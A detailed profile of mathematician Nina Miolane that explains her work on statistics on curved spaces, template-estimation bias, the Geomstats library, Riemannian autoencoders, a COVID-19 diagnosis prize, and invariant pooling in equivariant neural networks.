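# Nina Miolane: from geometric statistics to the Geometric Intelligence Lab at UC Santa Barbara

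## Education and the doctorate on the statistics of shapes, 2008 to 2016

Nina Miolane is a French mathematician and machine-learning researcher. She is an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where she directs the Geometric Intelligence Lab. She studies the geometry of data, brains and artificial neural networks.

In her September 2025 CV, Miolane lists preparatory classes in mathematics at Sainte-Geneviève in Versailles (2008 to 2009), a bachelor's and a master's degree in mathematics and physics at École Polytechnique, the French engineering school (2010 to 2012), and a master's in mathematical physics at Imperial College London (2012 to 2013). Before Polytechnique, she spent a year as a French Army lieutenant in Martinique. She did her doctorate from 2013 to 2016 at Inria, France's national research institute for computer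 science, and Université Côte d'Azur, in collaboration with Stanford, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Q & A with New COE Faculty* (2021).

Miolane moved from physics towards medicine before her doctorate. Her Imperial degree was in "Quantum Fields and Fundamental Forces", but her thesis for it, *Defining a mean on Lie groups* (Miolane, 2013), dealt with averages of geometric transformations. Her supervisors were Kellogg Stelle of Imperial and Xavier Pennec of Asclepios, an Inria medical-imaging team at Sophia Antipolis, which she thanked for its welcome. She later explained that she wanted to apply mathematics to something with a direct effect on society, and that Pennec's work had shown her Riemannian geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, applied to medical images. In Inria's *Nina Miolane Awardee of the L’Oréal-UNESCO Fellowship for Women in Science* (2016), she said she was now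 applying "the same mathematics that I used to describe black holes" to brains.

According to the same article, her doctoral supervisors were Pennec and Susan Holmes, a professor of statistics at Stanford. Pennec had already written a long synthesis of the mathematics she needed, *Statistical Computing on Manifolds for Computational Anatomy*, as his habilitation (the French qualification to direct research). Holmes brought a statistician's perspective and co-wrote the papers on templates, which study how an estimator behaves. Miolane and Pennec wrote the paper on transformation groups without her. From 2015 the two supervisors also led a joint Inria and Stanford team called GeomStats, which has the same name as Miolane's later software library, Geomstats.

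### Averages on curved spaces

Computational anatomy uses mathematics to model the shapes of organs and how they vary between people. Its first obstacle is that adding two brain shapes and dividing by two does not give a meaningful average.

Directions in space are a simpler example of the same problem. Each direction is a point on a sphere of radius 1. The north pole has coordinates (0, 0, 1), and one point on the equator has coordinates (1, 0, 0). Their ordinary average, (0.5, 0, 0.5), lies inside the sphere, so it is not a direction. The sphere is a manifold, a space that may curve as a whole but looks flat close up. On a manifold, the usual substitute for the average is the Fréchet mean, the point with the smallest average squared distance to the data, measured along the surface. Here it is the point halfway along the arc between the two directions, at 45 degrees north. Unlike an ordinary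 average, a Fréchet mean need not be unique. For the north and south poles, every point on the equator is a Fréchet mean.

Rotations of the sphere form a group, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. Rotating two directions rotates their mean in the same way. If only the angle between the two directions matters, and not how the pair sits in space, then all pairs with the same angle count as one object, and the set of these objects is the interval from 0 to 180 degrees. This interval is a quotient space, in which each point represents a family of objects that differ only by a transformation in the group.

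Miolane's doctoral thesis, *Geometric Statistics for Computational Anatomy*, covers two ways of describing organ shapes mathematically. The first describes a patient's organ by the deformation that turns a reference shape, the template, into it, an idea that goes back to the biologist D'Arcy Thompson in 1917. The data are then elements of a group. The second takes the organ's configuration in space and discards its position and orientation, so the data lie in a quotient space. In a part on image processing, Miolane also worked out how to extend certain geometries that restrict the directions of movement from 2D images, where they were already in use, to 3D images.

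### A metric that most groups lack

A Lie group is a group that is also a manifold, so one can pass smoothly from one transformation to the next. Examples include the group of rotations of space and the group of rigid motions, which combine a rotation with a shift. A Fréchet mean of transformations requires a distance between them, which comes from a metric, a rule that gives the length of every small step. Lie groups have many metrics, and it is difficult to find one whose mean is compatible with the group structure.

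Suppose researchers average the deformations that carry a template onto each of a hundred patients. Changing the scanner's coordinate system composes every deformation with the same transformation on one side, and changing the template does so on the other side. Neither change is anatomical, so the mean should be composed with that same transformation and otherwise stay the same. This holds if the metric is bi-invariant, meaning that composing all elements with one fixed transformation, on the left or the right, leaves every distance unchanged. The mean of the inverse transformations is then also the inverse of the mean, so it makes no difference whether one aligns patients to the template or the template to patients.

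Without such a metric, the answer depends on an arbitrary choice. In her master's thesis, Miolane computed the mean of one set of rigid motions using a left-invariant metric, a right-invariant metric and a definition that uses no metric, and got three different results.

The connected Lie groups that have a bi-invariant metric are known to be exactly the compact ones (rotations, for instance), the commutative ones, and direct products of the two (*Means of Random Variables in Lie Groups*, 2025). Rigid motions, the simplest group in medical image alignment, do not have one. In three-dimensional space, however, they have a bi-invariant pseudo-metric, which drops the requirement that squared lengths be positive, as in relativity. Other groups without a bi-invariant metric could perhaps have a bi-invariant pseudo-metric too.

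In *Computing Bi-Invariant Pseudo-Metrics on Lie Groups for Consistent Statistics*, Miolane and Pennec (2015) presented an algorithm that determines whether a Lie group has a bi-invariant pseudo-metric. It works on the Lie algebra, the flat space of infinitesimal transformations that approximates the group near the identity. By a classification theorem, an algebra with a bi-invariant pseudo-metric splits into blocks that are either elementary (simple or one-dimensional) or built from a smaller algebra that also has such a pseudo-metric. The building step, called double extension, adds an elementary piece together with its dual. The algorithm reverses this process. It splits the algebra into blocks, looks for a double extension in each, removes it and repeats on what is left. If it gets stuck, no pseudo-metric exists. Miolane and Pennec ran it on scalings with translations, the Heisenberg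 group, a family of triangular matrices and rigid motions. They concluded in the abstract, reprinted on UC Santa Barbara's *AI/ML and Applied Math Conferences* page, that most of the groups in common use have neither a bi-invariant metric nor a bi-invariant pseudo-metric.

So the way out closes, and the thesis argues for statistics on Lie groups without any metric. Pennec had prepared the ground. Pennec and Arsigny (2012), in *Exponential Barycenters of the Canonical Cartan Connection and Invariant Means on Lie Groups*, had replaced the metric with a weaker structure that defines "straight" paths but no lengths. Their mean of the transformations g₁, …, gₙ is the element g that solves

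log(g⁻¹g₁) + … + log(g⁻¹gₙ) = 0.

Each term expresses a data point's departure from g as a vector, and the mean is the value of g at which these vectors sum to zero. For ordinary numbers, this is the ordinary average. If the data lie close enough together, the mean moves with them under left composition, right composition and inversion, as *Bi-invariant Two-Sample Tests in Lie Groups for Shape Analysis* (2020) explains. However, the mean no longer minimises a variance, since there is no distance to square, so the rest of statistics has to be redefined as well.

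Bi-invariance may not always be worth that trade-off. *Means of Random Variables in Lie Groups* notes that an application may call for a metric that is not bi-invariant, even on a group that has a bi-invariant metric. The negative result is decisive only for people who want their mean to respect all the group operations at once.

### A bias that more data cannot remove

Neuroimaging researchers usually compute the template iteratively. They take the first image as a provisional template, align all the others to it, average the aligned images, and repeat with the average as the new template. Geometrically, this computes a Fréchet mean in a quotient space. According to Inria's *Geometric Statistics in Computational Anatomy*, researchers had debated for twenty years whether this procedure finds the right template given enough data.

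In general, the estimated template does not converge to the true one. Miolane, Holmes and Pennec (2016) studied where the estimate settles as the number of observations goes to infinity, assuming that every observation is the same true template in a random pose, plus measurement noise. Their paper, *Template shape estimation*, appeared in the *SIAM Journal on Imaging Sciences* in 2017.

The simplest case needs only Pythagoras. Put a point at distance r from the origin of m-dimensional space, and measure its position with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Only the distance from the origin counts as "shape", so rotations change nothing. Aligning the observations means rotating them all onto one ray, and averaging them then means averaging their distances. Split the noise into a part e₁ along the ray and m−1 parts e₂, …, eₘ across it. The measured distance is

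√((r + e₁)² + e₂² + … + eₘ²) ≈ r + e₁ + (e₂² + … + eₘ²)/(2r).

Over many observations, e₁ averages to zero. Noise across the ray always lengthens the distance, so the squares don't cancel out, and each averages σ². The mean distance is therefore about r + (m−1)σ²/(2r).

With r = 10, σ = 2 and m = 3, this gives 10.4. Averaging ten thousand observations reduces the random error to about 0.02 but leaves the error of 0.4 unchanged, so more data only narrow the uncertainty around the wrong value.

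Miolane and colleagues proved that in general, when the noise is small, the bias is −(σ²/2)H, plus terms of order σ⁴ and an exponentially small remainder. H is the mean curvature vector of the template's orbit, which is everything the group can turn the template into. In the example, the orbit is a sphere of radius r. Its curvature vector has length (m−1)/r and points inwards, so the estimate shifts outwards by the amount above. If the orbits are circles of latitude on a globe, the estimate shifts towards the equator from either side. There is no bias if the template is on the equator, because the equator is a great circle and does not curve within the sphere.

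The small-noise formula does not hold where the orbit shrinks to a point. If the true distance is zero, the bias is proportional to σ instead of σ², and in three dimensions it is about 1.6σ. With σ = 2, a point at the origin would appear, on average, 3.2 away from it.

Earlier authors had already proved by contradiction that such means can be inconsistent when size is part of the shape, and others had seen the average drift towards pure noise in simulations of noisy signals. The curvature formula adds the cause of the bias and its size. It holds under the restrictive assumptions of one true template, a finite-dimensional space, and transformations that preserve distances. Brain registration with smooth deformations does not meet the assumption of finite dimension. Loïc Devilliers, who wrote a parallel doctoral thesis, showed that the bias also appears in spaces of possibly infinite dimension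 as soon as there is noise.

### Correcting the estimate

The paper's two corrections are bootstraps, which use simulated data to measure an estimator's error. Both corrections require a known noise level.

The iterative bootstrap treats the estimate as if it were the truth. In the example, averaging simulated noisy observations of a point at distance 10.4 gives about 10.785, an overshoot of 0.385. Subtracting this from the original 10.4 gives 10.015. A second round, simulated from 10.015, has an overshoot of 0.399, and subtracting that from 10.4 gives 10.001. Miolane and colleagues showed that the sequence converges to the true template when the number of observations is infinite. But each round relies on the assumed model, so a wrong model spoils the result.

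The nested bootstrap runs only two simulations, one from 10.4 and one from the re-estimate of 10.785. The second overshoots by 0.371, slightly less than the first, and the difference shows how the bias changes with the template. Correcting for both the overshoot and this change gives about 10.002. This version needs less data and is less affected by a wrong model, but it falls well short of a full correction when the noise is large.

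Often no correction is needed. The rule of thumb compares r, the template's distance from the point where its orbit would collapse, with σ. In the example the ratio is 5 and the bias is 4 percent. When the ratio falls to 1 or below, the bias is about as large as the template itself. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its simulations leave no doubt about the direction.)

The correction made little difference in one real data set, 24 images of rhesus monkeys' eyes with three landmarks on each. The mean shapes of eyes with and without glaucoma differed by 21.84 micrometres, and the correction changed this only to 22.18, even with an assumed noise of 400 micrometres. The error can be larger for proteins. For a protein with a radius of about 10 ångströms, errors of 0.3 ångström in the atoms' positions inflate the squared radius by 0.3 percent, but errors of 1.7 ångströms,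 which occur in the databases, inflate it by 8.6 percent.

### The bias in brain scans

A brain image has no single r and σ. Contrast is high at some boundaries and almost nil inside uniform tissue, so the bias should vary from place to place. In a follow-up paper, *Topologically constrained template estimation via Morse-Smale complexes controls its statistical consistency*, Miolane, Holmes and Pennec measured the bias across a template built from 136 magnetic resonance scans in the Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS), a public database.

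Flat regions are a plausible source of error. Many deformations leave a uniform patch unchanged, so it corresponds to the origin in the simple example. Noise adds small bumps, which the alignment step can then line up as if they were anatomy. In its account of the research, Inria likewise says that standard brain templates may show more detail than they should.

To control this bias, Miolane and her co-authors used the topology of the template, meaning how its peaks, valleys and level sets of brightness connect. They described this topology with a Morse-Smale complex, which divides an image into cells according to the peak one reaches by climbing and the valley one reaches by descending. They then changed the template computation so that it respects constraints on this structure and builds a hierarchy of templates, from simple topology to more complex. The method puts an upper bound on the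 bias but does not remove it, and the template loses fine detail.

"Unbiased" also has another meaning in this field. *Internally consistent and fully unbiased multimodal MRI brain template construction*, on a recent UK Biobank template, uses it for a template that resembles no one subject more than another. Such a template can still differ from the true anatomy, just as 10.4 differs from the true value even though it is not skewed toward any single observation.

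### Honours

Miolane's main award of the period was a L'Oréal-UNESCO fellowship in 2016. It came from the French national programme, "Pour les Femmes et la Science", which is separate from the better-known international prizes. The L'Oréal Foundation has run the programme since 2007 with the Académie des sciences and the French National Commission for UNESCO. Fondation L'Oréal's *Génération Jeunes Chercheuses* (2016) lists Miolane among 17 doctoral and 13 postdoctoral winners out of more than 1,000 applicants. According to her CV, she ranked 11th of 1,052. Doctoral winners received €15,000, according to Fondation L'Oréal.

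In 2014 she won first prize in the educational challenge of MICCAI, the main medical-imaging conference, and a France-Stanford visiting fellowship. In 2016 she received the Inria@SiliconValley fellowship that took her back to Stanford. Her thesis received a special mention, as runner-up, in the 2018 doctoral prize of AFRIF, the French association for pattern recognition.

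## Stanford, two start-ups and the Geomstats software, 2017 to 2021

Between her doctorate and her professorship, Miolane worked at Stanford and at two San Francisco start-ups. According to her CV, she was a software engineer at Caption Health from 2017 to 2018, a postdoctoral fellow and lecturer in statistics at Stanford from 2018 to 2021, and a senior software engineer at Atmo from 2020 to 2021.

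Her 2016 Inria fellowship started in September 2017, according to Inria, so it initially overlapped with her time at Caption Health. At Stanford she taught "Statistical Methods for Engineering and the Physical Sciences" in 2018 and 2019, and an introductory statistics course in 2019.

### Caption Health and Atmo

Caption Health, formerly Bay Labs, made software for ultrasound scans of the heart. These scans usually need a trained operator, because a small change in the angle of the probe can spoil the image. Axis Imaging News reported that the company trained a model to tell acceptable images from unacceptable ones and used it to build an interface that guides the user's hand. Miolane writes in her CV that she built an "intelligent ultrasound probe for cardiac imaging" there, and she told UC Santa Barbara that she developed techniques for diagnosing cardiovascular disease from the scans.

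The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the guidance software in February 2020, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA authorizes marketing of first cardiac ultrasound software with AI to guide user* (2020). Miolane had left by then. Her CV credits the company with the "1st FDA-approved AI-powered medical device", which is too broad, because the software was the first that the FDA authorised to guide users through taking heart ultrasound images. Ridley explained in *FDA recognizes AI-based image acquisition software* that the agency created a new category for it, alongside existing ones for software that helps to detect, diagnose or triage disease.

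Atmo, founded in 2020, forecasts the weather with AI. Miolane worked there on methods that combine deep learning with dynamical systems, the mathematics of how things change over time, to process very large sets of images. She already knew one of the founders, Johan Mathe. He had been on Caption Health's founding team, according to Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed Atmo, and he also co-authored the Geomstats paper. Vaisala Xweather, part of the Finnish weather-instrument company Vaisala, has since announced the acquisition of Atmo.

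Miolane's CV lists "TIME Best Invention of the Year" twice among her awards, for 2021 and 2024, and a profile on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, *Nina Miolane*, counts a TIME Best Invention among the recognitions of her work. More accurately, TIME honoured two company products that she had worked on in their early years, in each case about three years after she had left the company. TIME's *The Best Inventions of 2021* (2021) includes Caption AI among its 100 inventions, and the 2024 listing is for Atmo's forecasting system. TIME's *Atmo AI Weather Forecasting* names only one person, Mathe, and its performance figures (up to 40,000 times faster and 50 percent more accurate than traditional models) are the company's own.

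### Geomstats

Geomstats is an open-source Python library for geometry and statistics on curved spaces. Miolane started it with collaborators while the mathematics of her doctorate was still hard to use in practice. A researcher who wanted the mean of a set of rotations, or clusters in a set of shapes, usually wrote the geometry code by hand for that one problem, and others could not easily reuse it. *geomstats* (2018), the first paper on the library, blames this lack of a common framework for the slow spread of Riemannian geometry in machine learning. It notes that a curved space can enter a learning problem through the input (a brain scan summarised as a matrix), the output (the position and orientation of a camera) or the model's parameters.

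Geomstats represents a space (such as a sphere), the rule for measuring distances on it (the metric), and the learning algorithm as separate objects, so a clustering method works with any space and metric in the library. Most comparable libraries gave each space a single metric. Geomstats offers families of metrics, which is useful because the choice of metric can change the result, as Miolane had found when she averaged rigid motions in her master's thesis. Another class, called Connection, handles "straight" paths without lengths, the structure Pennec and Arsigny had used to build their metric-free mean.

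The algorithm for computing a Fréchet mean needs only two operations from the metric, the logarithm map and the exponential map. The logarithm map takes a data point and returns the vector that leads to it from a chosen base point. This vector lies in the tangent space, the flat space that touches the manifold at the base point. The exponential map does the reverse, taking a vector at the base point and returning the point on the manifold that it leads to. The algorithm starts from a guess, converts all the data into vectors at that guess, averages them and maps the average back to the manifold to get a better guess. It repeats these steps until the average vector is almost zero.

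On a globe, the north pole and the two points on the equator at longitudes 0 and 90 degrees have a mean that, by symmetry, lies on the 45-degree meridian, 54.7 degrees from each point. If the algorithm starts at the pole, the three points are at (0, 0), (90, 0) and (0, 90) in the flat tangent plane, with lengths in degrees. Their average is (30, 30), a vector of length 42.4, so the first round ends 42.4 degrees from the pole. The next three rounds end at 52.6, 54.4 and 54.7 degrees.

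The first round falls 12 degrees short because the flat map distorts the data. Distances from the pole are right, but the two points on the equator are 127 degrees apart on the map and only 90 on the globe. Each new map is centred nearer the mean, so the error shrinks. To average rotations instead of directions, the user changes the space and the metric but uses the same algorithm.

The main paper on the library appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in November 2020. Its twenty authors include Holmes, Pennec, Mathe and the statistician Claire Donnat. *Geomstats* (Miolane, Guigui and colleagues, 2020) lists spaces ranging from spheres and hyperbolic spaces to groups of rotations, covariance matrices and discretised curves. The learning part of the library follows the conventions of scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning, so that people who know scikit-learn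 can use it. The paper's first example groups ten random points on a five-dimensional sphere into four clusters, using four lines of code.

Miolane and colleagues also compared Geomstats with four other libraries. Three of them, Pymanopt, Geoopt and McTorch, specialise in optimisation and often replace the exponential map with an approximation that takes less computation. The fourth, TheanoGeometry, was the most similar to Geomstats. It could compute Fréchet means but had no learning algorithms or automated tests. The tests for Geomstats covered 92 percent of its code when it ran on NumPy, Python's basic numerical library, and less than 80 percent on the two deep-learning systems it also supported. The comparison covered features and engineering but not speed, and the developers conceded that staying faithful to the mathematics sometimes made the code less efficient.

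The library's two main additions since then, according to the publications page of the Geometric Intelligence Lab, are a module for probability distributions and a module for shapes. The first treats each distribution as a point on a manifold. A normal distribution, for example, is a point whose coordinates are its mean and standard deviation, and the distance between two such points reflects how easily the distributions can be told apart from data. The second module handles shapes described by landmarks, curves or surfaces, and so returns to the subject of Miolane's thesis. In her interview with UC Santa Barbara, she gave the example of grouping the shapes of cancer cells that had been exposed to different drugs. Guigui, Miolane and Pennec also wrote a long introduction to Riemannian geometry that teaches the theory alongside the code. Miolane organised hackathons for geometry in machine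 learning from 2019 to 2023.

### Learning a curved subspace

A mean reduces a data set to one point. Researchers usually then ask how the data vary around it, and whether a few numbers per subject would describe most of the variation. The standard tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat subspace that captures the most variance.

PCA has two weaknesses on curved data. Suppose the data lie along the 45th parallel of a globe. Longitude alone describes each point, but PCA needs two components because the parallel is a circle and a circle does not fit on a line. PCA also doesn't account for the globe's surface, so its best line passes through the interior, where no data can be. Principal geodesic analysis fixes the second problem by replacing straight lines with geodesics, which on a globe are great circles. It still can't fit these data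 with one component, because the 45th parallel is not a great circle.

In *Learning Weighted Submanifolds with Variational Autoencoders and Riemannian Variational Autoencoders*, Miolane and Holmes (2019) proposed a method that can follow such a curve. They presented it in 2020 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. The method builds on the variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses each data point into a few numbers, z, and a measure of uncertainty, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the data point from z.

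In the Riemannian version, the decoder produces a vector f(z) in the tangent space at a base point μ, and the exponential map carries this vector onto the manifold. The model of a data point is therefore

x = Exp(μ, f(z)) + noise,

where the plus sign is shorthand for random scatter along the manifold, with a probability that falls off with the squared distance, as in a bell curve. As z varies, Exp(μ, f(z)) traces a curve or surface that stays on the manifold and may bend in any direction. Training rewards the networks for rebuilding each point closely, with the error measured along the manifold, and penalises them if the encoder's distribution of z strays far from a standard bell curve. On a flat space, the method is an ordinary variational autoencoder. If f is linear, it becomes a probabilistic form of principal geodesic analysis.

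Miolane and Holmes rejected what might seem a simpler method, flattening the data onto one tangent space and training an ordinary autoencoder there. They did so because flattening distorts the noise, as it distorted the distance between the two equatorial points above, and so mixes up measurement error with geometry.

They tested the methods on simulated data on a sphere, with 10,000 and 100,000 points and several noise levels. Principal geodesic analysis had a systematic error. The Riemannian autoencoder recovered the true curve best, but an ordinary autoencoder came close when they projected its output back onto the sphere. The test favoured the new method because they had generated the data from its model.

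A second set of simulations, on a plane, a sphere and a hyperbolic plane, exposed a problem that resembles the template bias in Miolane's thesis. When the data are noisy, the learned curve comes out too flat and does not converge to the true one as the sample grows. Ordinary variational autoencoders have the same problem, and Miolane and Holmes suggested that it may explain why other researchers had found surprisingly little curvature in a space learned from images of handwritten digits. The problem may not matter to someone who only wants a compact code for each data point, but it is serious for anyone who wants to know the shape of the data.

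A functional connectome is a matrix of correlations between the activity of brain regions. Under many of the metrics in use, such matrices form a curved region within the space of all symmetric matrices. The study began with the question of whether different people's connectomes lie on a subspace of much lower dimension. Miolane and Holmes took 812 subjects from the Human Connectome Project, each with a 15-by-15 matrix. PCA and principal geodesic analysis found no such subspace. Both autoencoders used only five dimensions, even when they had up to 100 available, but those five captured at most 34 percent of the variance. Miolane and Holmes left open whether this was a real property of connectomes or a failure of the method.

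The experiment is also a weak test of the Riemannian part of the method, because the log-Euclidean metric they chose is flat. Under this metric, the distance between two matrices is the ordinary distance between their logarithms. (The paper mistakenly describes the metric as negatively curved.) On these data, the new method therefore amounts to an ordinary autoencoder applied to the logarithms.

### The COVID-19 prize

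In 2020 Miolane worked with Claire Donnat, the physician Jack Kreindler and the biologist Freddy Bunbury on a project that involved little geometry, a way to combine the result of a home COVID-19 antibody test with a person's symptoms and risk factors. The tests were cheap but unreliable, and caught as few as 70 percent of past infections in people without symptoms.

The principle is Bayes' rule. Suppose a person's risk factors imply a 20 percent chance of past infection, and the test detects 70 percent of infections and is negative for 90 percent of uninfected people. A negative result lowers the chance to about 8 percent. If the person also had symptoms that are six times as common among infected people as among others, the chance rises to 33 percent, so the negative result is worth rechecking.

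In mid-2020 nobody knew these rates well, and there were no confirmed diagnoses from which to learn them. Donnat, Kreindler and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Network for Combining Heterogeneous Data Sources in Medical Diagnoses*, estimated the rates and the diagnoses together using stochastic expectation-maximisation. This algorithm starts with provisional rates, computes each person's probability of infection and draws a random diagnosis using that probability. It then treats the drawn diagnoses as true, re-estimates the accuracy of the test, the frequency of each symptom and the weight of each risk factor, and repeats the process. It produces a probability of infection for each person, with a range of uncertainty.

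On simulated data with a test that was right 70 percent of the time, the method reached an accuracy of 86.6 percent. The simulation used the same model as the algorithm, so the gain is real only if the model's assumptions hold. One assumption is that the test misses infected people equally often whatever their symptoms, which is doubtful for a test that performs worst on people without symptoms.

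Donnat and colleagues then applied the method to 117 British healthcare workers, who had reported on 14 symptoms and two risk factors. They could not measure its accuracy on this group because they had no confirmed diagnoses, but they could examine individual results. For example, one man had tested negative less than ten days after an illness with fever, dry cough and shortness of breath. The method kept the negative diagnosis but attached a wide margin of uncertainty, which marked the result as a possible false negative.

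That September the software company C3.ai opened a competition for COVID-19 research, which drew 777 participants from 43 countries, according to the company. Bunbury, Miolane and Donnat won the first prize of $100,000 in December. Their entry extended the summer's paper by adding demographic, behavioural and geographical data, and estimated how likely each person was to be infectious or susceptible as well as the probability of having COVID-19, according to *C3.ai Announces COVID-19 Grand Challenge Winners* (2020). The judges assessed scientific merit and the likely public benefit of using the work on a large scale. Donnat, Miolane and colleagues also presented the diagnostic method at a workshop on machine learning for health at NeurIPS, a major conference in the field.

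## Building a laboratory at UC Santa Barbara, 2021 to 2026

Miolane moved to Santa Barbara in August 2021 to become an assistant professor in UC Santa Barbara's Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering. That September she told the university that she wanted to build computer representations of organs, cells and molecules from images and relate their shapes to health and disease. She called her new group the BioShape Lab.

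### From biological shapes to intelligence

The lab began by studying shapes at three scales. UC Santa Barbara's *ECE Research Initiative* (2022) gives the examples of misfolded proteins in Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease, the outlines of cancer cells, and hearts whose main pumping chamber changes shape under stress.

The first large grant was a three-year, $600,000 award from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to UC Santa Barbara's *Nina Miolane "Geometries of Life" (NIH R01 Grant)*, it paid for work on membrane proteins, the targets of more than half of prescription drugs. Cryo-electron microscopy fires electrons at frozen proteins and produces very noisy two-dimensional images, each showing the molecule in an unknown orientation. Rebuilding the 3D structure from these images resembles the template problem in Miolane's thesis, which also involved many noisy copies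 of one object in random poses. She worked on this reconstruction problem with Frédéric Poitevin of Stanford's SLAC laboratory and others, who developed CryoAI, a method that estimates the poses and the structure together. Miolane, Khanh Dao Duc of the University of British Columbia and Ashok Prasad of Colorado State University also compared the outlines of bone-cancer cells under different drug treatments.

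The BioShape Lab became the Geometric Intelligence Lab between autumn 2022, when the department's newsletter still used the old name, and October 2023. By then, Sanborn and Miolane (2023) had thanked members of the "UCSB Geometric Intelligence Lab" in *A General Framework for Robust G-Invariance in G-Equivariant Networks*. The lab's news items don't narrow this down, because one about a 2022 award uses both names.

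The lab's aim had also widened. In April 2024, the old BioShape web address carried a new mission statement about the "geometric signatures of natural and artificial intelligence", and the lab now seeks one mathematical framework for both brains and machines. Work on shapes continued. In October 2023, UC Santa Barbara announced Miolane's five-year CAREER award from the National Science Foundation (NSF) in *An NSF Early CAREER Award to Advance Geometric AI for Imaging Sciences* (2023). The award is for methods that track biological shapes over time and predict how they will change.

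### Discarding a rotation and nothing else

A rotated photograph of a cell still shows the same cell. A neural network can learn this from many rotated examples, or its designer can build it in. In group-equivariant networks, which Taco Cohen and Max Welling introduced in 2016, a layer applies every transformation in a group to each filter (a learned pattern) and compares each version with the image. With the eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees, each filter produces eight responses. Rotating the image by 45 degrees shifts the responses by one place, and the last moves to the front. The layer is equivariant, meaning that its output changes in a matching, predictable way when the image is transformed.

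A classifier's answer should not change when the image rotates. The usual solution is max pooling, which keeps only the largest of the eight responses. Suppose one image gives (3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and another gives (1, 2, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). No rotation turns one list into the other, yet the maximum is 3 for both, so pooling this filter's responses removes the difference between the images.

Sophia Sanborn, then a postdoctoral researcher in the lab, and Miolane replaced the maximum with the triple correlation. For a list f, with positions counted round in a circle, it is

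T(a, b) = Σ f(x) f(x+a) f(x+b),

where the sum runs over all positions x. Shifting f only changes the order in which one adds the terms, so T is invariant. But it separates the two lists above, since T(1, 1) is 14 for the first and 22 for the second. Products of only two values would not do, because a list and its mirror image always give the same totals. Ramakrishna Kakarala had already proved that the triple correlation is complete for practically every signal: if two signals have the same triple correlation, one is a transformed copy of the other.

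Sanborn and Miolane trained pairs of small networks with different pooling layers and roughly equal numbers of parameters. On randomly rotated handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 95.2 percent with max pooling to 96.5 percent with the triple correlation. When the digits were also reflected, it rose from 92.2 to 93.1 percent. On 3D objects, the gains were 1.8 points with rotations alone and 3.5 points with rotations and reflections.

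They also tried to fool the trained networks. They took 100 digits as targets and altered random images until a network's internal summary of each image matched that of a target. With max pooling, they found matching images for every target that looked nothing like the target. With the triple correlation, every match was a transformed copy of the target. This prevents an attacker from using an unrelated image with the same summary, but an attacker can still look for a small change that alters the summary and makes the classifier give a wrong answer.

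The drawback is that the number of outputs grows with the square of the group's size, and the computing time with its cube. Eight rotations, for example, give 64 pairs (a, b), or 36 without duplicates, and each pair requires a sum of eight terms.

### The bispectrum, in full and in part

The Fourier transform offers a cheaper route. It rewrites a list of n numbers as a sum of waves:

F(k) = Σ f(x) e^(−2πikx/n).

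F(k) is a complex number. Its size gives the strength of the wave that completes k cycles along the list, and its angle, or phase, gives the position of the crests. Shifting the list by s places multiplies F(k) by e^(−ikθ), where θ = 2πs/n, which changes its phase but not its size. The phase of a wave with three cycles therefore changes three times as much as that of a wave with one.

One could discard the phases and keep the sizes, which do not change, but most of the signal's structure would go with them. The bispectrum keeps the relations between phases. It is

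B(j, k) = F(j) F(k) F*(j+k),

where the asterisk reverses the angle. After a shift, the three factors contribute e^(−ijθ), e^(−ikθ) and e^(+i(j+k)θ). The exponents add up to zero, so B(j, k) stays the same. The bispectrum is itself the Fourier transform of the triple correlation and holds the same information.

It also holds that information many times over. Mataigne, Mathe and colleagues (2024), in *The Selective G-Bispectrum and its Inversion*, used this redundancy to keep only a few of the coefficients. For eight shifts, the reconstruction goes as follows:

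1. B(0, 0) is the cube of F(0), the sum of the list, and so gives F(0).
2. B(0, 1) equals F(0) times the squared size of F(1), and so gives that size. The angle of F(1) depends on the unknown shift, so one may set it to zero for now.
3. B(1, 1) gives F(2), B(1, 2) then gives F(3), and so on up to B(1, 6), which gives F(7).
4. One adjusts the angle until the rebuilt list contains only real numbers. This leaves the eight shifted versions of the original and no others.

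Eight coefficients thus replace 64. The procedure fails if it has to divide by a Fourier coefficient that is exactly zero, which has probability zero in noisy data.

This result was already known for shifts. Mataigne and colleagues gave a selection algorithm for any finite group and proved that the selection is complete for all commutative groups, for the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon, and for the symmetries of an octahedron. The usual summary, |G| coefficients instead of |G|² for a group of |G| elements, is exact for shifts but overstates the savings when the order of the transformations matters, because some coefficients are then matrices. For the octahedron's 24 rotations, four matrices replace 25, but those four contain 172 numbers, compared with 576 in the full version, according to *bispectrum* (Mathe, Mataigne and colleagues, 2026).

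The 2024 accuracy results, in percent, depend heavily on the number of filters:

| Test | Filters | Max pooling | Selective bispectrum | Triple correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotations | 24 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Digits, rotations and reflections | 4 | 78 | 93 | 96 |
| Letters, rotations | 24 | 76 | 77 | 80 |
| Letters, rotations and reflections | 20 | 71 | 74 | 79 |

With many filters, max pooling loses little, because many maxima still describe an image well. With two filters, its accuracy on digits fell below 60 percent, while the two complete methods, the selective bispectrum and the triple correlation, stayed above 85 percent. The selective bispectrum is therefore most useful in small networks. Its training time grew in proportion to the number of rotations, as with max pooling, while the triple correlation's grew with the square of that number.

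Oddly, the selective version does worse than the triple correlation, even though both are complete. Mataigne and colleagues suspect that the triple correlation's redundancy helps. Completeness guarantees that the information is there, but a small classifier still has to extract it, which may be easier when it comes in several forms.

### From eight rotations to any angle

The theory for finite groups does not apply directly to real images, because an image can turn by any angle and a rotation never changes a point's distance from the centre. In *Selective Disk Bispectrum*, Myers Lantow and Miolane (2025) described images with waves suited to a disk, for which the same cancellation of angles works. The number of coefficients they keep grows only in proportion to the number of waves, and they proved that the image can be rebuilt from these coefficients up to a rotation. They also recovered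 images from many noisy, rotated copies, which is another form of the thesis problem. Because the coefficients do not depend on orientation, they can be averaged without first aligning the copies, the step that biased the templates.

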